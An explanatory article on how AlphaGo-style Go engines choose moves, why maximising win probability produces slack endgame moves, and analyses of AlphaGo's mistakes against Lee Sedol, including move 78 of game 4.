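# Win-probability objectives and odd play in AlphaGo-style Go engines

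## How AlphaGo-style engines choose a move

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it won all five formal games of a match against the European champion, Fan Hui, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's later versions were stronger still, as were the open-source engines that copied their design.

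These engines sometimes play strange moves. AlphaGo gave away points when it was ahead, and it played badly after one unexpected move in the only game Lee won. Engines of the same family have made pointless threats in lost positions and have misread ladders, which are forced zigzag chases across the board that beginners can follow. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, regardless of the margin. Some of this behaviour may follow from that goal, and some may be ordinary bad play that the engine's strength usually hides. Telling the two apart requires a little knowledge of Go and a fairly exact understanding of what the engine computes.

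### The game

Black and White take turns, starting with Black, placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points along the grid lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player captures an opposing string by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board.

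Most rule sets forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. This rule makes some groups permanently safe. If a black group encloses two separate empty points, White would have to fill both to capture it, but filling either one first is illegal. The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls such spaces eyes, and a group with two of them is alive. A group is dead if live enemy stones surround it and it cannot make two eyes. Players rarely capture dead stones, and instead remove them by agreement when the game is over.

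Another rule applies to a ko, a position where the players could otherwise capture and recapture a single stone forever. The player who has just lost the stone must play elsewhere before retaking it. During a ko, a threat in another part of the board can therefore be worth making even if it gains nothing in that area.

The game ends when both players pass. AlphaGo's matches used Chinese rules, which count area. In John Tromp and Bill Taylor's *The game of Go*, a very compact statement of rules in this style, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the empty points that connect only to her colour. The higher score wins. (The British Go Association teaches territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and prisoners instead. The two methods almost always agree.)

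Black moves first, an advantage the British Go Association puts at about 7 points, so White receives compensation called komi. Tournaments often set komi at 7.5 because the half point rules out a draw, and AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol used that figure. If Black ends with 184 points of area and White with 177, komi brings White's total to 184.5 and White wins by half a point. If one of White's points went to Black instead, Black would win 185 to 183.5. Further points for Black would not change the result, because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. When the players are of unequal strength, the weaker one can start with up to nine extra stones on the board, called handicap stones.

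### AlphaGo in 2016

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and that a game lasts about 150 moves. This gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo narrows the search with two neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few candidates, and a value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program need not play every line to the end.

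The DeepMind team first trained a 13-layer network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were strong amateurs, ranked between 6 and 9 dan on KGS. On positions held back from training, the best version of the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time. The team also trained a much cruder predictor, the rollout policy, which looks only at small local patterns. It was right 24.2% of the time but took only 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

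A network trained this way imitates people, good moves and bad alike. To turn it towards winning, the team made a copy and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training on games that an engine plays against itself is called self-play. The reward was zero for every move before the end of the game. At the end it was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Writing z for that final reward, p(a|s) for the probability of playing move a in position s, and ρ for the network's weights, the adjustment after each move was

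Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

The update makes each of the winner's moves slightly more probable and each of the loser's moves slightly less probable, including good moves in lost games and poor moves in won ones. Over many games these errors average out. But the game result z has only two values, so a fifty-point win and a half-point win affect the weights equally, and no later step in AlphaGo's training uses the margin.

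After a day of this training, the new policy network won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated humans. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source program.

The value network was trained last, again to predict z, the result of the game. The first attempt, which used complete human games, failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost the same, at 0.226 and 0.234.

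The value network's output runs from −1 to +1. Adding one and halving gives the win probability, or winrate, from 0 to 1. The network estimates how often the player to move would win if AlphaGo's own policy network played both sides from that position. Silver and colleagues would have preferred the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute that. If the policy network mishandles some kind of position, the estimate can be wrong too.

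Points affect the network's estimate only by changing how likely a win is. A thirty-point lead survives more later mistakes than a one-point lead, so large leads will have turned into wins more often in self-play, and the network should rate them higher. Suppose one move leads to a small win with probability 0.95 and another to a thirty-point win with probability 0.90. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, their expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.80, so an engine that maximises expected reward takes the small win.

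At the board, AlphaGo combines the networks by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations from the current position, one pass at a time. For every move in the tree the program stores three numbers: the prior probability P from the policy network, the number of visits N (passes of the search that have gone through the move), and the average result Q of those passes. Each pass starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

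Q + u, where u = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

The term u is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has not yet explored much. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so in the long run the search chooses moves by Q. The constant c was 5 for the match against Fan Hui.

Eventually the pass reaches the edge of the tree, a position known as a leaf, and AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. It asks the value network for an estimate v. It also runs a rollout, in which the quick, crude rollout policy plays both sides to the end of the game. The program works out the final score of the rollout, then keeps only the winner, as a z of +1 or −1. The leaf's value is the mixture

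V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

with λ set at 0.5. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.3. A single rollout is very noisy, but the program runs thousands, and it adds each V to the average Q of every move along the path.

When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average value (Q). These are usually the same move, since the search keeps returning to moves that do well. Silver and colleagues preferred the visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers, whereas a move with only three visits can have a high average by luck. If the two measures disagree, the match version searches for longer. It resigns if its best winrate falls below 10%.

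Each component made the program stronger. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins about 79% of the time, the full single-machine program rated 2,890. It rated 2,416 with rollouts but no value network, 2,177 with the value network but no rollouts, and 1,517 with the policy network alone and no search.

The formula for u also shows how a very strong engine can overlook a move. Suppose the policy network gives a move a prior of one in a thousand, while the favourite has a prior of one half and a Q of 0.4, which is a winrate of 70%. If an untried move's Q counts as zero, then after 1,600 visits, nearly all of them to the favourite, the neglected move's score is 0.2 and the favourite's is about 0.46. The search has still not tried the neglected move, and will do so only after about 7,400 visits. Positions deeper in the tree get fewer visits than the root, so an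 improbable reply there can go untried for the whole search.

AlphaGo took its priors from the network trained to imitate humans. The self-play network was the stronger player by itself, but AlphaGo played better with the human-trained one, presumably, the team wrote, because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The search therefore mostly explored moves that strong amateurs would have considered.

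### AlphaGo Zero and the open engines

The version that played Lee Sedol was much the same, but it had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program instead of by the policy network alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2017, described a redesigned program, AlphaGo Zero. It used no human games and started from random play. It had no rollouts, and a single network produced both the move probabilities and the winrate. In self-play it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's visit counts and its winrate closer to the final result. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

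The reward stayed at +1 or −1. The test for replacing the network that generated training games also ignored the margin, since a new network only had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. Two other details of the training are relevant to odd play. During self-play, the team added random noise to the priors at the root of the search tree so that the program would sometimes try moves to which it had given low priors. To save computing time, the program also resigned clearly lost self-play games, except in the one game in ten where resignation was switched off. The network must therefore have seen relatively few late positions in which one side was hopelessly behind.

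DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's trained network, and most of what outsiders know about how this design plays comes from copies. The developers of Leela Zero call it a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers supplied the computing power to train it. For each position, its training files record the stones, the player to move, the visit counts from the search and the game's result as 1 or −1. They don't include the score, so a network trained on them can't directly learn the margin of victory. Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (2019) is an open version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

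### Wrong objective or weak play

An odd move by one of these engines can be a specification effect or a capability gap. A specification effect is odd behaviour that the stated objective permits or rewards, so even a perfect player with that objective might show it. A capability gap is odd behaviour that works against the engine's objective, because the engine misjudged a position or failed to calculate something. More training should shrink a capability gap, but it will not remove a specification effect and may even make it more pronounced, since a better player exploits whatever freedom the objective leaves.

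One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a perfect player with the same objective could have played the move. Silver and colleagues define an optimal value for every position in Go, found by working backwards from the end of the game. The value of a finished game is its result, and the value of an earlier position is the best result that the player to move can force. With a komi of 7.5 there are no draws, so this value is always +1 or −1, and a perfect player would never give a position a winrate of 70%.

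In a won position, every move that keeps the win is worth exactly +1 under AlphaGo's reward, whether the final margin is half a point or fifty. A perfect player trained on this reward has no reason to prefer one such move to another, so it could give up forty-nine points without making a mistake by that standard. It would never play a move that turns a win into a loss, so an engine that does so has a capability gap.

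The perfect-player test gives almost no information in a lost position, where every legal move is worth −1 and a perfect player could play any of them. It also shows only what the objective allows, not why a real engine picked one of several equally good moves. That choice may come from the priors, search noise or a misjudgment that doesn't affect the result. The test is also hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the optimal value of a typical middle-game position. Analysts have to rely on stronger engines or very deep search, which can be wrong about the same positions.

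The alternative is to change the engine and see whether the odd play stops. If it stops when engineers change the objective, for example to reward points as well, and playing strength stays the same, the old objective was responsible. If it stops when they add search or training but keep the objective, the cause was a capability gap. Strength must stay the same in the first test because a new objective usually means a new training run, and if that run makes the engine stronger, the added strength alone may have ended the habit.

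The second experiment has some theoretical support, because the basic form of MCTS converges on optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit. Unlimited search would therefore remove every capability gap and leave only the oddities that the objective permits. Real experiments use far less search, so an oddity that survives a tenfold increase may be a specification effect, or it may be a capability gap that needs a thousandfold increase to close. A positive result, in which the oddity disappears, is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. An oddity can also respond to both changes, in which case the objective left the engine free to play badly and the engine's poor judgment determined how it did so.

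A third cause, which fits neither definition well, is that the engine may have learned one set of rules and then played under another. Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaGo Zero paper that the program used Tromp-Taylor scoring in self-play and search, but played all tournament and evaluation games under Chinese rules. They had good reason to use Tromp-Taylor scoring, because human scoring gives no definite answer when a game stops before the boundaries are settled.

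The two methods differ over dead stones. If Black has surrounded 20 points in a corner with a single dead white stone among them, human players agree that the stone is dead, remove it and give Black all 20 points. Under the bare Tromp-Taylor rules, the stone counts for White, and the 19 empty points around it connect to both colours and count for neither player, a swing of 21 points. Tromp and Taylor's page offers removal by agreement as an optional shortcut. An engine trained on the bare rules therefore has good reason to capture dead stones before it passes. This looks like dithering to a human opponent, and under territory scoring each unnecessary move inside one's own area would lose a point.

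Komi can cause the same problem. The value network of the 2016 AlphaGo learned only from games with a komi of 7.5, whereas handicap games normally have little or none. If Black leads by four points on the board and there is no komi, Black is winning, but a network trained at 7.5 would evaluate the position as lost for Black, and the engine would choose its moves accordingly. Silver and colleagues avoided this in their handicap tests by keeping the 7.5-point komi and giving the weaker program extra stones.

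This kind of mismatch is the easiest of the three causes to check, because it only requires scoring the final position under both sets of rules. If the engine won under its training rules but lost under the match rules, its play may have been sound for the game it learned.

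## AlphaGo's slack moves when it was ahead

A slack move gives up points without changing who wins. Go players who followed AlphaGo's games in 2016 and 2017 noticed many slack moves, mostly late in games that AlphaGo was winning, and argued about whether to call them mistakes. DeepMind's reward did not penalize slack moves. Go programmers had adopted this reward before DeepMind did, and they had good reasons.

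### Why programmers chose win probability

In the early 2000s, most Go programs looked for the move that led to the most territory. Keh-Hsun Chen (2004) argued in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees* that this was the wrong goal. He wrote that it would suit a game played for a dollar a point, but a tournament counts a one-point win the same as a hundred-point win.

His main example is a game that his program, Go Intellect, lost at the FOST Cup, a computer Go championship. Go Intellect was playing Black and led by about 20 points, but one of its groups was not yet safe. One more move there would have practically guaranteed the win. The program instead played where its search found more territory, and White eventually killed the group and won.

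In a made-up example, a safe move wins by 20 points for certain. A greedy move wins by 35 points four times in five, but one time in five it loses a group, a 60-point swing that turns the win into a 25-point loss. The greedy move's expected margin is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × (−25) = 23 points. A program that maximises expected margin therefore chooses it, and loses one game in five that the safe move would have won.

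The Go Intellect game is a slightly less clear example. Chen writes that the greedy move seemed to gain territory "within the search horizon", so the search may not have reached the moves that killed the group. A program with a better goal but the same search could have made the same mistake.

Chen's own tests support this. He built a version of Go Intellect that estimated its chance of winning from its lead and the number of boundary points still open. With a 20-point lead at move 130 and 40 open points, for instance, the estimate was 75%. Chen remarks that for human experts that lead would be almost a sure win, so the chance of winning depends on who is playing. The new version worked well in quiet positions. When groups were fighting, it played slightly worse than the ordinary version because it could not judge who would win the fight. Chen got better results by keeping the territory search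 and adjusting it, for example by making the program attack less when it was probably winning.

Monte Carlo programs supplied the missing estimate. They use playouts, which are rollouts with largely random moves that continue until the game is finished and the winner is clear. Not all the early versions counted wins. In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone, which combined playouts with a growing search tree, used the score of each playout as its value. By the time of Coulom's 2007 slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, the program was counting wins and picking the move with the best winning rate. MoGo also treated each playout as a win or a loss. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* describes it as the first Go program to use a tree search called UCT.

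Random playouts sometimes produce extreme scores, which makes their average a poor guide. A playout that ends in a 60-point win because a large group died by accident counts as much in an average of scores as 120 half-point wins, but it counts as only one win in a winning rate. In *SAI*, the first of two papers on the Go engine of that name, Morandin, Amato and colleagues make the same argument about AlphaGo's kind of search. If it averaged scores, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, and the engine would play worse. They add that the strongest programs have used a win-or-loss reward since the pioneering Monte Carlo work.

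### Prudence and indifference

An engine that maximises its winrate can play slack moves for two quite different reasons.

One explanation for the slack moves is prudence. If AlphaGo can either keep a 12.5-point lead with a winrate of 0.985 or settle the last fight on the board and keep a 1.5-point lead with a winrate of 0.990, it takes the smaller lead. It gives up 11 points to raise its winrate by half a percentage point. Human professionals also make such trades when they are ahead. Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan amateur, pointed this out in yamiyodare's *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a forum thread that began just after the match with Lee Sedol, and said there was nothing unusual about it.

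The other reason is that late in a won game, several moves may all be certain to win. Their winrates are then practically equal, so something other than the objective has to decide between them. The engine may give up ten points without improving its chance of winning.

Morandin and colleagues' model of the winrate helps to show when each case arises. In simplified form it is

winrate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · lead))

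where the lead is the expected final margin, with komi included, and β measures how settled the game is. In the prudent example, the 12.5-point lead has a β of about 0.33 and the 1.5-point lead a β of about 3.1. So the smaller lead is safer only because the board has become about nine times as settled. A move that gives up eleven points and leaves the position as complicated as before cannot be prudent.

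Near the end of the game, β rises to about 10, the highest value that Morandin and colleagues consider meaningful. Leads of 2.5 and 10.5 points then both give a winrate of 1 to ten decimal places. Once the search can reach the end of the game, even a half-point lead counts as much as a larger one. In a second paper, *SAI* (2019), Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient, a problem in training neural networks where the learning signal shrinks to almost nothing. When the winrate is close to 0 or 1, they write, the engine cannot use it to tell optimal moves from suboptimal ones.

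If every move has the same average result Q, the search chooses by the bonus u alone, which spreads the visits in proportion to the policy network's priors. AlphaGo would then play the move with the highest prior. In the 2016 version, the priors came from human games, so that move would often be a sensible endgame move.

However, small errors in Q can easily override the priors. Suppose two moves have priors of two thirds and one third, and the search runs for 100,000 visits with c = 5, the constant from the match against Fan Hui. If the less favoured move's winrate is too high by about half a percentage point, both moves get the same number of visits, and any larger error makes the less favoured move the one played. AlphaGo Zero's priors did even less to preserve good endgame habits, because they were trained to match the visit counts of earlier searches, and nothing in those searches favoured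 a large win over a small one.

Half a percentage point is also the gap in the prudent example, so a slightly higher winrate does not prove that a slack move was prudent. It is more useful to check on the board what the player gained in exchange for the lost points. Bill Spight, another player in yamiyodare's thread, accepted that a player who is ahead can often play safe, but he thought many of the programs' moves looked "silly, particularly in the endgame" rather than safe.

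### The evidence from AlphaGo's games

The match against Lee Sedol is a poor place to look for small margins because nobody counted a final score. All five games ended in resignation, as VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) points out. Lee came closest to a count in game 5, which he resigned after 280 moves when he was "down a couple points", according to the American Go E-Journal (2016).

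The match showed how much the score and the winrate can differ. Towards the end of game 1, the professional commentator Michael Redmond was still calling the game "very close". Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, frowning and shaking his head at this. His technical team could see AlphaGo's evaluation, which the public could not, and he knew AlphaGo was winning. Both men may have been right, since a lead of a few points is a close score but can still be very safe.

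In May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and won all three games. Only the first game was played through to counting. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (2017) reports that the players continued to the last neutral point and that AlphaGo, playing White, won by half a point, a margin that one intersection would have reversed.

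Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that it chooses what it rates as "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". New Atlas reports that AlphaGo took an early lead and that, according to its makers, the program sometimes gives up points if it predicts this will help later.

Prudence may explain many of the moves that reduced AlphaGo's lead, but the final margin can't confirm this. A half-point win could equally come from indifference to the margin, or from a game that was close throughout. Telling these explanations apart would require AlphaGo's winrate before and after each point it lost.

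Games that AlphaGo played against itself are better evidence, because both sides are equally strong and no human errors affect the margin. After the Ke Jie match, Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) announced the release of 50 of them. Redmond reviewed many of these games in a video series and often found the leading side losing points carelessly in the endgame. A lead of a couple of points some 20 moves from the end would shrink to half a point. The leading side never lost a game this way, but it did not seem to gain any safety from the points it gave up. Redmond attributed the habit to the objective, which gave the leading side no reason to keep those points.

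This looks like indifference to the margin of victory, though the evidence is one expert's impressions rather than a count of moves. An engine that was bad at endgames should sometimes have given up enough points to lose, but in these games AlphaGo kept a narrow lead.

As examples, Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of a game in *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's 2017 book on AlphaGo's games, and, more generally, the games in the book that did not end in resignation. Their discussion, in the second *SAI* paper, doesn't give AlphaGo's winrate at the two moves or say how many points each lost, so the examples show that strong players found fault with AlphaGo's endgame, but not why it played that way. Their stronger evidence comes from later experiments on engines that take the score into account.

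Other Monte Carlo programs had the same habit. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), a forum thread about the Japanese program Zen, a 5-dan amateur with the username macelee reported from about 30 of his own games that the programs did not seem to choose endgame moves by their value in points and gave up points "quite easily" when they were leading. These programs had little in common with AlphaGo's neural networks, but they also evaluated moves by counting wins.

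### Move 58 of game 5

AlphaGo's move 58 in its last game against Lee Sedol also lost points, but it is much harder to explain. AlphaGo was playing White and had a group in a fight in the bottom right corner. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, later wrote a commentary on the game, *Game 5*, with access to the program's data. Fan writes that White had a severe connecting move at this point, and that many of the live commentators had already seen that Black was in trouble. If the white stones escaped, he writes, the game would be decided immediately. Instead of connecting, AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for Black's reply at 59, and the group died.

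Fan calls this choice "foolish" by the human standard of looking for the best move. But when he studied the data, he found that the winrate had barely changed and that AlphaGo was not confused the way it had been in game 4, which it lost. He gives no figure for move 58 itself, but the winrate was 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68, and 92% at move 144.

Fan also thinks that the dead stones had some use. At move 60 AlphaGo played an attachment that Black could have refuted before the exchange in the corner. After the exchange, the refutation no longer worked because White could revive the dead stones during it. He suggests that this compensation may have been the purpose of the exchange.

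During the game, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, tweeted that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake because "it didn't know a known tesuji" (a clever local tactic). Brueck (2016), in *Google AI Wins Final Go Match*, quotes a tweet Hassabis sent after the win, marvelling at AlphaGo's comeback from "the initial big mistake". Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, reports slightly more guarded remarks, in which Hassabis said AlphaGo "seemed" to have made quite a big mistake.

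*Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post that quotes the tweet about the tesuji, describes the mistake as hard to believe because the tesuji is common in the games AlphaGo trained on. According to the post, Hassabis later said that the policy network had most likely learned the tesuji, but that Lee's follow-up was probably better than AlphaGo had predicted.

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes one early move as an apparent mistake that may have been creative and effective. On the same page, Redmond places the apparent mistake at move 48, ten moves before the exchange that Fan criticises, so the commentators may not all have had the same move in mind. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports Redmond's view that AlphaGo's mistake in the corner probably lost only about 5 points and was not fatal.

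The flat winrate that Fan reports is AlphaGo's own estimate, so it does not rule out every blunder. If AlphaGo had overlooked a strong reply by Lee, its winrate should have fallen once Lee played it, and apparently it did not. But if AlphaGo overlooked a strong move of its own, the winrate would have stayed flat, because the estimate never included the win that the move offered. Fan himself writes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to wrap up the game.

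Neither kind of slack explains this move well. AlphaGo's winrate was far from 1, so it had no reason to be indifferent to points. Five points is most of the value of moving first, and with more than 200 moves still to play, keeping them should have noticeably raised its chances. Prudence doesn't explain the move either, since the winrate barely changed and AlphaGo's stones didn't become visibly safer.

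So AlphaGo either made a fair exchange whose compensation the human commentators undervalued, or missed the connecting move. The later rise in its winrate is weak evidence for a fair exchange, because Lee could have made mistakes in the meantime. Fan's analysis of the connecting move and Hassabis's comments both suggest that AlphaGo missed something, and a capability gap seems the more likely explanation. Comparing the two moves with a stronger engine could test this.

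A less dramatic case came more than 200 moves later, at move 264. Further down the forum thread, Spight noticed that AlphaGo had taken an endgame play worth 1 point when one worth 1.25 was available. He called it a misstep, not a mistake, because it did not affect the result and may not have cost even a point. AlphaGo's lead was small but very safe by then, so indifference between the two plays is a reasonable explanation here. Spight worried that the same choice could have lost the game if the rest of the board had been different.

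### Points as a buffer against later errors

Spight had raised that worry near the start of yamiyodare's thread. In the opening post, yamiyodare complained that AlphaGo could win but could not win by more, and another player asked why it should need to. Spight answered that a player who makes smaller plays in a winning position may later make an error larger than the remaining lead. Robert Jasiek agreed, writing that AlphaGo could ignore the score if it played the endgame perfectly, but that it did not.

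A player with the username mitsun replied that the computer already takes this risk into account, since the winrate includes the chance of a later error. Another, Kirby, added that extra points are not the only protection. He said that giving up a few points may be worthwhile to get a simple position, where the engine is less likely to meet a move it has not considered. Spight objected that the winrate is itself an estimate and can be wrong.

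Even a small error in the engine's estimates can make the safer-looking move the worse one. In the earlier example, the engine preferred a 1.5-point lead at 0.990 to a 12.5-point lead at 0.985. Suppose there is a probability h, which neither estimate includes, that the engine has misjudged something worth 5 points. That mistake would turn the 1.5-point lead into a loss, but not the 12.5-point lead. The true chance of winning with the small lead is 0.990 × (1 − h), which falls below 0.985 when h is greater than about half a percent. If h is 2%, the small lead wins about 97% of the time and the large lead 98.5%, so the engine has given up 11 points and reduced its chance of winning.

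Mitsun's reply holds for errors that occur in self-play, since the value network's estimates already reflect them. But in self-play both sides have the same weaknesses. If neither side can tell that a group is in danger, neither will attack it, and the network never learns that a lead depending on that group is unsafe. Spare points are useful against errors like this, which the winrate doesn't account for.

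David Wu, who later wrote the engine KataGo, gave the most careful reply to Spight under the username lightvector. He agreed that programs gave up points for no gain before proving that they could win without those points. Zen and other programs had lost games this way when they were around strong amateur level. They overestimated their position in one part of the board, gave away points elsewhere because they seemed to be winning, and ended up behind when the misjudgment became clear.

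According to lightvector, slack moves never lost a game by themselves. The program's evaluation of the position must also have been wrong, because with a correct one it would have played to keep the points it needed. Correcting the evaluation would save the game just as surely as correcting the slack moves, and was much easier in practice. In theory, programmers would never need to work on the slack moves. He also thought experience had shown winrate to be far better than any measure of expected points tried so far.

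Uberdude, another player in the same discussion, pointed out that better judgment had not yet removed the problem. Zen had by then reached the level of top professionals, and in a game against Park Junghwan at the World Go Championship it was ahead by about the value of komi. It lost part of that lead, probably through the slack play that comes from maximizing the chance of winning. It lost more near the end because it mistook some dead stones for stones in seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture, and because of problems with komi and the difference between Chinese and Japanese rules.

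One participant, uPWarrior, suggested a compromise in which the engine would estimate both the winrate and the margin. Whenever two moves differed in winrate by less than a tiny amount, such as 0.01%, it would play the one that won by more. The extra points would be a buffer against possible blind spots. This rule should prevent most of the slack moves that come from indifference, with almost no reduction in winrate. It would not change the choice of the engine that took the 1.5-point lead, because its two winrate estimates differed by fifty times that threshold.

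## Lee Sedol's move 78 and AlphaGo's wrong reply

Lee Sedol lost the first three games of the match and won the fourth, on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's move 78, a stone in the gap between two black ones. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimate of its winrate stayed high for several more moves before suddenly falling. Slack play can't explain the loss, since a slack move by definition doesn't change who wins. It is harder to establish what went wrong inside the program, and the explanation DeepMind gave three months later was tentative.

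### The wedge and the reply

AlphaGo played Black. Lee took territory early along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence at the top and in the centre, and then invaded it. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports Redmond's view that Lee had been trying this strategy since game 2 without success. By move 77 it seemed to be failing again. AlphaGo would win if it kept most of the centre.

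Players call a stone placed between two enemy stones a wedge. The diagram below shows the part of the board where Lee played his. It comes from *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread that apetresc (2016) started. X is Black, O is White and the asterisk is move 78. Letters name the columns, skipping I, and numbers name the rows.

```
     H J K L M N O P Q R
13   . . O . . X O . . .
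12   . . . . X X O . . .
11   . . X * X O X O O O
10   X . . . . O X X X O
 9   . O . X . O . . . .
 8   . . . . . . . . . .
```

The wedge at L11 separated the black stones at K11 and M11, which were part of the wall around Black's centre. White had a stone at K13 inside that wall and a string of three at N9, N10 and N11 outside it. Those three cut off four black stones to their right, which had only three liberties. The wedge could therefore help White on both sides of the wall.

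The wedge stone had two liberties, L10 and L12. AlphaGo, playing Black, could have played L10 to put the stone in atari, one liberty away from capture. Instead it played K10, which supported the stone at K11 but took neither liberty from the wedge, and Lee had time to add a stone at M10, next to his string of three.

AlphaGo then put the wedge stone in atari from above with L12, and Lee played K12, connecting to K13. The fight moved to the right, where AlphaGo tried to contain White's string with N8 and P8, but Lee broke out through O9 and P9. After his move 86, the four black stones had one liberty left, and AlphaGo extended at move 87 to save them.

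### Whether the wedge should have worked

On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). The Chinese professional Gu Li called it divine. Garlock reports that a day later, after going through the variations carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move did not work. It had somehow provoked a fatal mistake from AlphaGo. Senior members of the DeepMind team had gone over the game with him that night and again at breakfast, and were still trying to understand the mistake.

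Other professionals reached the same conclusion, and players collected their analyses in the thread that apetresc started. Kim Myungwan, commentating for the American Go Association, found nothing that worked for White if Black answered at L10. In a video after the game, Zhang Dongyue also found no good white reply to L10. An Younggil published what he thought was Black's strongest line. It begins with L10 but still requires accurate play from Black, who three moves later needs a quiet protective move at G10, well away from the wedge, to prevent a cut.

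L10 would have left White with a difficult game, but one close enough to play on. Kirby, one of the forum players, passed on an analysis in which White gives up on breaking out, takes about 10 points off Black's area at the top and gains about 15 on the right.

The players also disagreed about how hard L10 was to find. The first instinct of Uberdude, a 4-dan amateur, was to play atari, but An said he had not seen L10 while watching the game. In a later part of *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie had both discussed the wedge on their broadcasts without covering L10, so some of the best human players made the same mistake as AlphaGo, at least for a few hours.

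Solomon first suspected that move 78 was a trick play, but withdrew the suggestion because a trick play deliberately avoids the best move, and White had nothing better. Lee's account supports this. At the press conference, he said he had looked for another move and found none, and that the praise puzzled him.

### How the winrate stayed high

Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but only came to that realisation around move 87. He then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016).

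He did not say how far it fell. The documentary *AlphaGo* shows the DeepMind team watching the numbers. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine-made transcript of the film, somebody reads out a figure of about 45% some time after the first sharp drop. The film is edited, so this figure can't be matched to a move.

The 70% estimate at move 79 may have been reasonable. If L10 keeps Black ahead, Black was still winning when AlphaGo had to reply. But the search wrongly predicted that K10 would preserve the lead, and it apparently kept predicting a win while Lee broke through the wall.

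The averaging in MCTS can cause this kind of delay. Suppose White's refutation of K10 takes four accurate moves, each with a prior of 10%, and Black's replies are forced. Until the search has seen how the line ends, White's options all look about equally good, so the search spreads its visits in proportion to the priors. Of 100,000 passes that begin with K10, only about 10 follow the refutation to the end. Nearly all the rest stop at positions that the value network still rates at 70%, so the average hardly changes.

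Each accurate move White plays makes a pass ten times as likely to reach the end of the refutation. After two of the four moves, about 1,000 passes in 100,000 reach it, and after three, about 10,000 do. The search also picks White's moves by how good they are for White, so once a few passes have returned bad results for Black, many more follow the same line. The winrate can therefore stay level for several moves and then fall within a single search. In the real game, Lee played four moves between AlphaGo's moves 79 and 87, though nobody has published the priors for them.

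This example also depends on the value network being wrong. If the network had rated the positions halfway along the line as dangerous for Black, the average would have started to fall much earlier, even if no search pass reached the end.

### One in 10,000

Writers on the match often say that move 78 had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and they say the same of AlphaGo's own most celebrated move, move 37 of game 2. DeepMind gave the figure for both moves, so writers aren't confusing the two. In a post just after the match, Google said that, based on its data, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and "again" gave 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move. Both figures are still on Google DeepMind's current page about the program, *AlphaGo*.

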